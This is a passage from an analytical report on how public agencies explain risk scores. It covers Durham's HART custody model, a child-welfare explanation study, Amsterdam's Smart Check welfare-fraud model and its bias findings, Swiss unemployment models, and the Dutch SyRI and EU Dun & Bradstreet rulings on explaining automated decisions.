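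HART also counted intelligence reports without using their contents. People with a low forecast averaged about 2 reports, compared with 47 for moderate and 71 for high. A path could show that a suspect had more than a certain number of reports, but an officer would have to open them to find out whether they were credible. A one-page list of the 34 facts, printed with the vote count, would have been more useful for this than the trees, because it would have shown the officer what to verify and, by omission, what the model hadn't used.

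Oswald and colleagues propose a checklist called ALGO-CARE instead of full disclosure. Its questions include whether officers keep their discretion, how people are told that an algorithm has been used, and whether the force can call on a data scientist to explain the model, as it might call on a forensic pathologist. Such an expert could be valuable in court but would be little help to an officer making a decision in a custody suite at night.

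Another question on the checklist is whether information is available about the effect of each factor on the outcome, "in a similar way to a gravity matrix". The gravity matrix is a guide police use to decide how to deal with an offence, based on its seriousness and any aggravating or mitigating factors. This standard is hard for HART to meet because, according to Oswald and colleagues, its decision points depend heavily on the ones before them. A factor may therefore have no single effect to report, just as a recent move has none in the example tree.

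### HART against the custody sergeants

Urwin compared 888 forecasts that officers made between September and November 2016 with HART's forecasts for the same people. The two sets matched in 56 percent of cases. More than half the forecasts in each set were "moderate," so many matches would be expected by chance. Given how often officers and HART used each of the three classes, chance alone would have produced matches in about 45 percent of cases.

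HART and the officers differed most about high risk. HART rated 15 percent of suspects high risk, while officers rated only 6 percent that way. When HART forecast high risk, officers agreed about one time in ten. Urwin suspects that officers preferred the middle risk category because a mistake at either extreme would have serious consequences. Some of the gap probably also comes from how the force weighted different errors, since it designed HART to forecast high risk more often than the evidence alone would suggest.

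Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, later reported Barnes's preliminary findings on people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. After two years, HART had been right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers 52.2 percent. For forecasts of low risk, HART was right 78.8 percent of the time and the officers 66.5 percent.

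Neither overall figure is high. In the 2013 data, calling everyone "moderate" would have been right in 48 percent of cases. But overall accuracy may be an unfair test of HART, because it gives cautious and dangerous errors the same weight, which Durham did not want to do.

Thompson also reports that HART was right for 89.8 percent of people who returned for a serious offence, and officers for 81.2 percent. This is hard to believe as worded. If officers still chose "high" for about 6 percent of suspects, and about 12 percent went on to a serious offence, officers could have identified at most about half of that group. The figures may instead be the share of people with a high forecast who were arrested again for anything, which would be close to the 88 percent in the 2013 test.

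The whole difference of 1.6 percentage points in accuracy between HART and the officers came from cases where they disagreed, because when they agreed they were right or wrong together. If they disagreed about as often as in the earlier sample, that would be roughly 440 cases in every 1,000, and HART would have been right in only 16 more of them than the officers. Always following HART would therefore have gained very little, and so would always ignoring it. Officers needed a way to tell in which disagreements HART was likely to be right. The forecast alone couldn't provide that, and nobody tested whether an explanation could.

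Barnes had designed the model he was evaluating, and the published figures are preliminary. Kent and colleagues recommend independent evaluation for this kind of tool. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, or in 2021, according to Kent and colleagues. Both attribute this to the resources needed to keep refining and updating the model under proper ethical and legal oversight.

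### How child-welfare screeners work

*Sibyl* (2021) is the best-documented attempt to design explanations with frontline staff. Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

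The model in the study was a LASSO regression trained on 461 factors, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, often zero, and adds up the results. Because the model is not a tree, the study is evidence about explanations in casework but not about decision paths.

The researchers began by watching screeners for two days in December 2019, before the score was in use. A screening team spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly reviewing the details, with only one or two minutes spent discussing the decision. The screeners listed risk factors, such as a very young child, and weighed them against protective factors, such as a mother who had taken steps to keep a violent partner away.

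Next, three teams reviewed real past cases with the score available. They had reservations about the score and tended to disregard it when it conflicted with their intuition. When asked whether a score had made them reconsider, one team replied, "No, [we were] surprised it is that low." The same team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately, and worried that people might just look at the number and stop thinking critically. Another team looked again at a family's history to work out why the score was so high.

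In interviews, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model had given a particular score, how much each factor mattered, and what could change to reduce a child's risk. The researchers pointed out that the model couldn't answer the last question because it had learned correlations rather than causes.

### Five explanations and too much information

Zytek and colleagues designed five screens and asked the screeners for comments. They then tested four of the screens with 13 screeners and, separately, with 12 data or social scientists who had no screening experience. Each participant saw seven written reports of possible abuse, each with a score and the explanations, decided whether to investigate, and said which screens had helped. The table gives the share of case reviews in which participants called each screen helpful.

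| Screen | What it showed | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | how much each factor raised or lowered this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | past cases with the same score and how many led to removal | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | the new score after changing up to four factors | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | which factors mattered most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |
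| Similar Cases | the histories of similar children | not tested | not tested |

The screeners clearly preferred a list of feature contributions, which resembled the lists they already made. The contributions were calculated with SHAP, the method on which TreeSHAP is based. At the screeners' suggestion, the researchers added a view with risk and protective factors side by side. They also avoided the terms "positive" and "negative", because a positive contribution means higher risk, which is bad for the child.

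The screeners' main complaint about the two general screens was that they gave too much information. They thought these screens could be useful in training but not during a live decision, when they had a few minutes for the whole case. Some said the same about the similar-cases screen. Others had a more serious concern, that deciding one family's case by looking at another's could lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers therefore left it out of the test. The screeners also worried that colleagues might treat the sandbox as advice, but they thought supervisors could use it to review decisions afterwards.

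Even the favourite was too long, because the original version listed all the factors, including many with almost no effect. One participant asked to see only the ones that mattered. The revised version showed ten, with a button for the rest. Age also caused confusion because it appeared several times, once as a number and again as a series of true-or-false statements about age groups. An age group could have a large effect while the age itself had none. The researchers combined these factors and added up their contributions. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings".

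These changes would help readers of tree paths too, since "Gender is False" in the Rotterdam text is the same mistake. But the contribution list may not work as well for trees, because it hides interactions between features. The screeners' model had no such interactions because its weights were fixed.

The test also measured what people found helpful, not whether they made better decisions. The written reports were real, with the names changed, but the researchers generated the factor values artificially to protect privacy, so there was no true outcome to compare the decisions with. Some participants noticed that the report and the factors didn't match. In live casework, a mismatch could indicate a wrong record, but here it may have come from the artificial values.

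### Overriding a score and deferring to it

The Sibyl study suggests that non-experts defer to the model more than screeners do. The non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for screeners. One non-expert had no idea what was going on in a report and "completely" deferred to the model. Another used the score to justify closing a case without looking at all the factors. Since both groups had the same explanations, the difference probably came from the screeners' knowledge of the work. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made either group defer more or less than the score alone would have.

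The screeners' reasons for trusting the score are not very reassuring. The most common was that it agreed with their intuition, much as Urwin had feared for custody officers. In five answers, people cited the number of factors listed, such as "very few risk factors", which is a poor guide to how much those factors matter. On the other hand, one participant noticed a problem that nobody could have spotted from the score alone. Missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a risk score, and the participant couldn't imagine why that would protect a child.

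A screener who notices an odd factor still has to correct for it, and Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. When screeners thought the model was wrong about a case, they tended to disregard its score entirely. This is safe if they have good information of their own, but they also lose whatever the score got right.

Better evidence on overriding comes from staff who had no explanation of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the call workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had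 told them and with the family's records. This was an observational study of one county, so other differences between the cases could have contributed, but it covered real errors and real decisions, which is rare in this research.

In a 2025 randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, child-protection teams with access to a score also did not follow it mechanically, and they saw no explanation of it either. Together, the two studies suggest that staff can disagree with a score sensibly without seeing how it was calculated. They don't show whether an explanation would have helped, because neither study gave one to some staff and withheld it from others.

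The main experimental evidence that explanations can increase deference comes from the apartment-price experiments, in which people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting a bad prediction. The study randomly assigned what people saw, but its participants were laypeople without professional knowledge, more like Sibyl's non-experts than its screeners. The evidence for overriding comes from professionals who had no explanations. A caseworker with a decision path differs both from them and from the laypeople with explanations who provide most of the evidence for deferring.

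Police checklists are another comparison, because officers can see every question on them. Kent and colleagues describe DASH, a set of questions that UK forces use to assess domestic-abuse cases. Its author intended it to structure a conversation with the victim, but officers' gradings now help determine who gets specialist support. In one study that Kent and colleagues cite, officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance. Being able to see every question did not make those predictions accurate, although it might still help a supervisor understand why an officer chose a grade.

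Deferring more to a risk tool could improve decisions on average if the tool is much better than its users, even if staff missed more of its errors. Kent and colleagues argue that risk tools are generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement, citing a recent analysis of 31 studies. But HART outperformed the sergeants by 1.6 percentage points, so deferring to it more could have improved decisions much less.

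Durham's officers had to commit to a forecast before they could be influenced by HART's, which was hidden from them. This suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on an explanation. A force could ask for the officer's forecast, then reveal the model's, and require a second look whenever the two differed. In the later apartment-price experiments, people who had seen the formula corrected its mistakes better when they made their own estimate first. With HART, more than four cases out of ten would have needed a second look. Even answering two questions was a burden for officers with many other duties, and they skipped the questions about a fifth of the time during Urwin's study.

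## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a legible score without long decision paths

The Colorado screeners' favourite explanation was a list of feature contributions. For an ensemble of ordinary trees, software has to work out this list after the model has produced a score. Amsterdam tried a type of model, called Smart Check, that calculates the score directly from the contributions. In 2023, the city used it to choose which benefit applications to investigate.

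### One curve for each fact

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Like Rotterdam's model, an EBM combines many small trees, but each tree normally uses only one factor. The software fits a small tree using age to the errors in the current scores, then one using the address, then one using missed appointments, and repeats the cycle. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) limited each tree to at most three leaves in the version it tested on Swiss data.

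The trees that use age use no other factor, so the software can add up their leaf values for every possible age. This gives a single curve showing how much each age adds to or subtracts from a person's total. Once every factor has a curve, the trees are no longer needed. Rotterdam's trees couldn't be merged this way because a single tree could use several factors.

The formula is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k),$$

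where *p* is the score, $\beta_0$ is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and $f_j$ is the curve for factor *j*. The last sum is optional. It covers a limited number of pairs of factors, each of which a designer can draw as a coloured grid. The total is in log-odds, as it probably was in Rotterdam.

Suppose the benefits office replaces the example tree with an EBM that has no pairs. It trains the EBM on past cases in which the tree's eight groups of claimants are equally common and have fraud rates equal to the tree's scores. Each curve would have a single step, with roughly these values:

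| Factor | Adds to the total | Subtracts from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Age | under 30: +0.25 | 30 or over: −0.25 |
| Days at this address | under 365: +0.25 | 365 or more: −0.25 |
| Missed appointments | 2 or more: +0.30 | 0 or 1: −0.30 |

With a starting value of −0.45, the example claimant's total is −0.45 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.30 = −0.15, which a caseworker could check by hand. This total converts to a score of 0.46.

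Turning 30 subtracts 0.50 from everyone's total, whatever their other answers. The claimant's total falls to −0.65 and the score to 0.34. Turning 30 always lowers the score, but the size of the drop varies a little because converting log-odds to a score shrinks differences near 0 and 1. This claimant's score falls by 0.12, while the score of an otherwise identical claimant with no missed appointments falls by 0.10.

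The EBM wrongly lowers the example claimant's score at age 30, where the tree raises it from 0.30 to 0.55. It does so because the fraud rate was lower for older people in the other three combinations of answers. With a grid added for each of the three pairs of factors, the EBM would score everyone within 0.02 of the tree and flag the same people. The caseworker would then have three curves and three grids to read, and a birthday would no longer change everyone's total by the same amount.

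### What Amsterdam built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' initial screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and screen applications with less bias than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

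The model used 15 factors, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city sent applications with a score above 0.56 for further investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although in practice caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

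*Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public description of Smart Check, states that staff received a label indicating whether an application was worth investigating. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. The city planned training and written instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much. The register describes the data behind each label as transparent and explainable. However, it doesn't specify whether staff saw the 15 contributions or only the label, so the results can't show whether a readable score helped anyone judge an application.

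### Bias in the first model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

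These comparisons use one of several possible measures. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the first model:

| Measure | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who didn't need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
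| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on Dutch citizens by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups.

That choice could not make the third measure equal as well. The percentages imply that about 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of the Dutch ones didn't need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, it would still have flagged 35 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

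The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among those who had not needed it, the city did the reverse. Suppose 100 past applicants with several addresses all had a non-Western nationality, and 60 of them had needed investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.8 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.2, the rate falls from 60 to 50 percent, and the curve for addresses drops at that point. Nobody can see the adjustment in the finished curve, just as nobody could see from the votes in Durham's forest how the force had weighted its errors.

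After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, though the Algorithm Register gives April to July. It processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The number of investigations went up, but they were hardly more or less likely to be justified.

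openresearch.amsterdam, a research site run by the city, gives a rosier account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Lighthouse findings are more convincing on the false positives because they come from counts that the city supplied for each group. Any comparison with caseworkers is shakier. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced their screening during the pilot, although Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications.

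"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The finding may be stronger or weaker with the real counts, but three months of applications is not much data for comparing several groups.

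### What nobody could read from the curves

The cut-off probably caused the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. If half the training cases but only 7 percent of live applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an application scored at 0.56 would have only about a 9 percent chance of deserving it. For an application at the cut-off to have a 56 percent chance, as in training, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

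In an EBM, this error is entirely in the starting value. Subtracting about 2.6 from everybody's total would correct it without changing any of the curves. Someone who studied every curve could therefore understand exactly how assets or previous benefits affected the score and still not notice that the scores were far too high.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, because a curve shows only how a fact changes a total. How often the model wrongly flags women also depends on how many women have each combination of facts and how many of those flagged are flagged correctly. The invented EBM, with a cut-off of 0.50, flags only people under 30 who have recently moved and have missed 2 or more appointments. Suppose 20 of every 100 men and 10 of every 100 women fit that description one year, and half the flags are wrong. The office then wrongly flags 10 men and 5 women. If the proportions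 swap the next year, it wrongly flags 5 men and 10 women, with the same curves and cut-off.

Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but the example shows why people had to find the problem by checking results. Smart Check had no curve for gender or nationality, so an auditor had to look up those facts separately and compare them with investigators' findings.

The journalists had the model and its code, but they couldn't measure its bias without the outcomes. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to take the results partly on trust. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some of its figures for the reweighted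 model didn't match its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### The objections, and the decision to stop

The strongest opposition to Smart Check came from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives, which told the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate. It also called the use of age discriminatory, and the city removed age from the model. Neither objection was about how readable the model was. To object to the use of age, the council needed only a list of the factors, and an agency can publish that list for any type of model.

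Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the reweighting could reduce bias against migrants overall but leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off. He also questioned whether it was legitimate to judge people using data on past behaviour. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project, arguing that its usefulness didn't justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

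A law professor, a mathematician and a philosopher doubted that the model was explainable enough. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) accept that an EBM is easier to explain than Rotterdam's model, because anyone can see what each factor contributed, but they point out that how it arrives at each contribution is still a black box. A letter could correctly tell an applicant that their assets had added 0.40 to the total without explaining why that amount of money was suspicious. They also ask why the city never explained its decision not to use a simpler system based on written rules.

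Later that November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about one more year to test and improve the model. The city council backed the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

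### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that agencies making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In Räz's summary of her argument, explanations of opaque models mislead people because they don't faithfully reflect what the models do, and readable models are often just as accurate. Räz accepts the first claim and tested the second on Swiss administrative records from 2014 to 2019, with 164,000 to 181,000 cases a year. The models predicted who would receive unemployment benefits in each of their first 12 months out of work, as about one jobseeker in five did.

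Räz measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Each model learned from one year's cases and predicted the next year's.

| Model | Type | AUC, 2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | opaque | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| Gradient boosting | opaque | 0.767 | 0.750 |
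| EBM | readable | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | opaque | 0.749 | 0.744 |
| Logistic regression | readable | 0.744 | 0.759 |

XGBoost, a fast form of gradient boosting, did best in both years. In 2019, the final test, it correctly ranked 26 more of every 10,000 such pairs than the EBM did. But the EBM ranked only 4 more correctly than logistic regression, so an agency that already uses logistic regression might gain very little by switching from its fixed weights to the EBM's curves. All three opaque models were ensembles of trees, and Räz didn't test a decision tree on its own, so the results don't show how much accuracy an agency would lose by using a tree small enough to print.

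The full EBM was also large, with 57 curves and 30 grids, so reading the whole model means reading 87 charts. Räz limited the number of grids because adding more made the model harder to read, even though it improved accuracy. Removing 12 of the curves and some of the grids lowered accuracy only slightly, and in an early test a version with only five curves still had an AUC just under 0.74.

Five of the curves also had sharp spikes and drops, which an expert in the field judged to be errors. The model may have learned quirks of the training data. A jobseeker whose income was at a spike would have got a noticeably different score from someone earning a few francs more. Räz smoothed the curves, with a fairly small loss of accuracy. This is good evidence for Rudin's side, because an expert could see the fault and a developer could repair that one part of the model. In an opaque ensemble, the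 same fault might have been spread across hundreds of trees.

A readable curve can still lead to bad advice. In the smoothed version, the risk of long-term unemployment rose with previous income above about 6,000 francs. Räz suggests that a caseworker might advise people in that range to lower their income expectations. That advice assumes that expecting less would shorten their search, but the curve shows only that people with higher previous incomes were more often out of work for a year. Räz didn't test how caseworkers or jobseekers used the curves.

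Making the EBM fairer across age groups took a separate step. With a cut-off low enough to identify 80 percent of the people who became long-term unemployed, the model produced more false positives in older age groups. Räz then set a different cut-off for each of three age groups, so that people who did not become long-term unemployed were about equally likely to be flagged at any age. This reduced the share of long-term unemployed people the model identified from 80 to 66 percent. The curves stayed the same, but two people with identical scores could be classified differently because of their ages. Räz notes that this method works equally well on an opaque model.

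### Legible models after Amsterdam

Smart Check's failure doesn't refute the case for readable models. An opaque model trained on the same 3,400 investigations would have had the same doubtful labels and the same excess of suspicious cases. The city would also have needed a surrogate tree or calculated contributions to explain it, with all their problems. Räz's results suggest that readable models lose very little accuracy, so an agency that will score people anyway should need a strong reason to choose an opaque one.

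But the argument for readable models is that they should replace opaque ones, and Amsterdam also had to decide whether to use a model at all. To decide, the city needed to know how often the model was wrong, whom it was wrong about, and whether caseworkers did better. It learned the most from comparing flags with the results of investigations, which it could have done with any model, readable or opaque.

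The same test is the only one of these methods that works on caseworkers, because they have no curves to inspect. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping it, the city also chose to return to a process with its own biases. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

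## What people who are scored are entitled to be told: the SyRI case and European law

Amsterdam let journalists examine Smart Check and published a description of it, whereas the Dutch State kept the workings of its fraud-detection system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), secret even from the judges who ruled on it. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, largely because nobody outside the government could check how it selected people. Five years later, the EU's highest court set out what an explanation of an automated decision has to contain, but neither court required anyone to disclose a decision path.

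### A "simple decision tree" that the court never saw

SyRI combined records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A data-processing foundation replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. When the model produced a possible hit, the foundation restored the person's identity and passed the file to analysts at a government inspectorate. If the analysts thought the person worth investigating, the minister issued a risk report, which could stay in a register for two years.

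The government announced each project in its official gazette but had no duty to tell individuals that it had processed their data or issued a report about them. People who knew that the register existed could ask to see it.

Several civil-society groups and a trade union took the State to court, describing SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning. The State replied that SyRI only compared existing, factual records using "a simple decision tree". It said the system was not self-learning and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence.

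The court said it could not assess whether the State was right to describe SyRI as a simple decision tree, because the State had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, or offered any other information that the court could objectively verify. The court was willing to assume, from what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but the legislation would have allowed it.

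The State did disclose an outline of the model, which consisted of risk indicators, "links" and a cut-off. Each indicator earned a person points, and less probable indicators earned more. A total below the cut-off did not produce a hit. The legislative history gave a few examples of indicators, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood combined with several newly registered vehicles. The State withheld the actual list of indicators, the data used in each project, and the evidence that the indicators worked.

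The outline sounds more like a points system than a decision tree. In a points system, an extra garage would count the same for everyone. Perhaps the unexplained "links" connected the indicators as a tree would. Nobody outside the government could tell, so a person with a risk report couldn't know whether correcting one fact would have made any difference.

### Why the legislation failed

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with private life for purposes such as the country's economic well-being, but only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. This requires a fair balance between the purpose and the intrusion.

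The court accepted much of the State's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was a pressing need, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social-security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8. But it found that the legislation had too few safeguards and that SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

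Nobody could verify how the State's "simple decision tree" was created or what steps it contained. The court therefore found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. People without a report had a similar problem, because they couldn't find out whether the State had processed their data on proper grounds. The example claimant, at 29, would be one of these people.

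Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased connections with low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Analysts reviewed each hit, but this did not reassure the court because their method was secret too. An agency that defends a secret score by saying that a caseworker checks it could face the same objection.

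Besides the lack of transparency, the court objected that no independent body checked in advance whether a project needed all the data it was going to link. It also left room for some secrecy, because it objected to the combination of no insight into the model and no other legal safeguards to compensate. A law that kept the model confidential but let an independent inspector test it might have survived.

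The claimants never saw the tree. They had asked the court to order the State to disclose the models used in two projects, but the court refused, saying that they could seek disclosure through a separate administrative procedure. ESCR-Net, a network of human-rights organisations, reports that the State announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. The ruling therefore ended SyRI without giving anyone a right to a particular explanation. It also came from a national court of first instance, so courts in other countries don't have to follow it.

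### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a more specific right. When an organisation makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), and its interpretation applies throughout the EU.

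The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. When she tried to find out why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

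An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing more. A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency must disclose. The expert it appointed recommended giving the customer the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For the example tree, those ranges would include "under 30" and "30 or over". The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the information.

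The Court of Justice put less emphasis on the formula. It held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and why it produced their result. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language, so that the person understands which of their data it used. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision.

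Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complex calculation must still be explained. If Rotterdam's model had made decisions of this kind, printing 500 paths would not have satisfied the ruling, and the number of paths would not have excused the city from giving an explanation.

The words "actually applied" also create a problem for surrogate trees. The invented surrogate that contradicted the claimant's flag at 30 was concise and easy to read, but it described a procedure the office did not apply. The Austrian customer had received something similar, and the Court said the agency would have to explain any difference between the score it had shown her and the actual profile.

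The Court added that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not call it one.

### Two notices for the same claimant

Suppose the example claimant has just turned 30, and the office's software refers the claim straight to investigators without any member of staff checking it. A notice that gave only the decision path would read:

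> Your score is 0.55 because you are 30 or over, you have missed 2 or more appointments, and you have been at your address for at least 365 days.

The notice is short and true, and it identifies the data. The Court's objection to describing every step hardly applies when there are only three conditions. But the notice doesn't mention the cut-off, so the claimant can't tell whether 0.55 is high. It also doesn't say that the settled address raised the score, or that a different answer to any of the three questions would have prevented the flag. A claimant would find it hard to contest the decision with so little information.

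A notice that would probably meet the ruling could read:

> A computer program selected your claim for investigation, and no member of staff took part in the decision. Being selected does not mean that you have done anything wrong. The program gave you a score of 0.55, and it selects everyone who scores 0.50 or more. It used three facts from your record: you are 30, you have missed 3 appointments, and you have been at your address for 400 days. For people aged 30 or over, missing 2 or more appointments raises the score, and also being at the same address for at least 365 days raises it further. A change in any one of these facts would have kept you below 0.50. You would have scored 0.20 with 0 or 1 missed appointments, 0.40 with less than 365 days at your address, or 0.30 if you were under 30. If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us and we will correct it and calculate your score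 again. You can also ask for a member of staff to review the decision, give us your side, or challenge the decision.

The exact figures of 3 appointments and 400 days are there to help the claimant find mistakes. The Court pointed out that the right to check one's own data comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives people access to that data. An office that explained its procedure perfectly would still have to give the claimant the record. In the earlier example of the typing error, the claimant might not have questioned a notice that said "under 365 days", but most people who have lived somewhere for more than a year would notice that "40 days" was wrong.

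### What the ruling leaves open

The Court did not say that a statement about different data is always enough, or that every explanation needs one. It left that to the Vienna court. A statement that works for three facts may not work for a model like Rotterdam's, where it could list as many as 70 changes.

The Court also didn't say how many alternatives an organisation must mention, or which ones. An office could tell the claimant only that someone under 30 would have scored 0.30, which is true but wouldn't help the claimant contest the missed appointments. The purpose of the right suggests that the office should include the facts a person could plausibly dispute.

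The ruling also does not clearly entitle the claimant, who is 29, to the most useful warning, which is that they will be flagged at their next birthday. The right concerns a decision that someone has already made, and an office could argue that not flagging a person has no significant effect on them. It could also say, correctly, that it had used only the claimant's age and address.

Because of the word "principles", the office might have to explain why a settled address counts against older claimants. If so, it could truthfully say only that past cases with those facts were more often labelled as fraud. The judgment requires an explanation of the procedure but does not require the procedure to make sense.

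The biggest uncertainty for public bodies is whether the right applies when a caseworker is involved. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. The child-protection teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills did not follow their score mechanically, so a similar team in Europe might fall outside the rule, although a team that nearly always followed the score might be covered.

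In the SyRI case, the Hague court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it didn't always lead to an investigation or a penalty. A claimant could cite this finding if an office argued that a flag is too minor to count because it only starts an investigation. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

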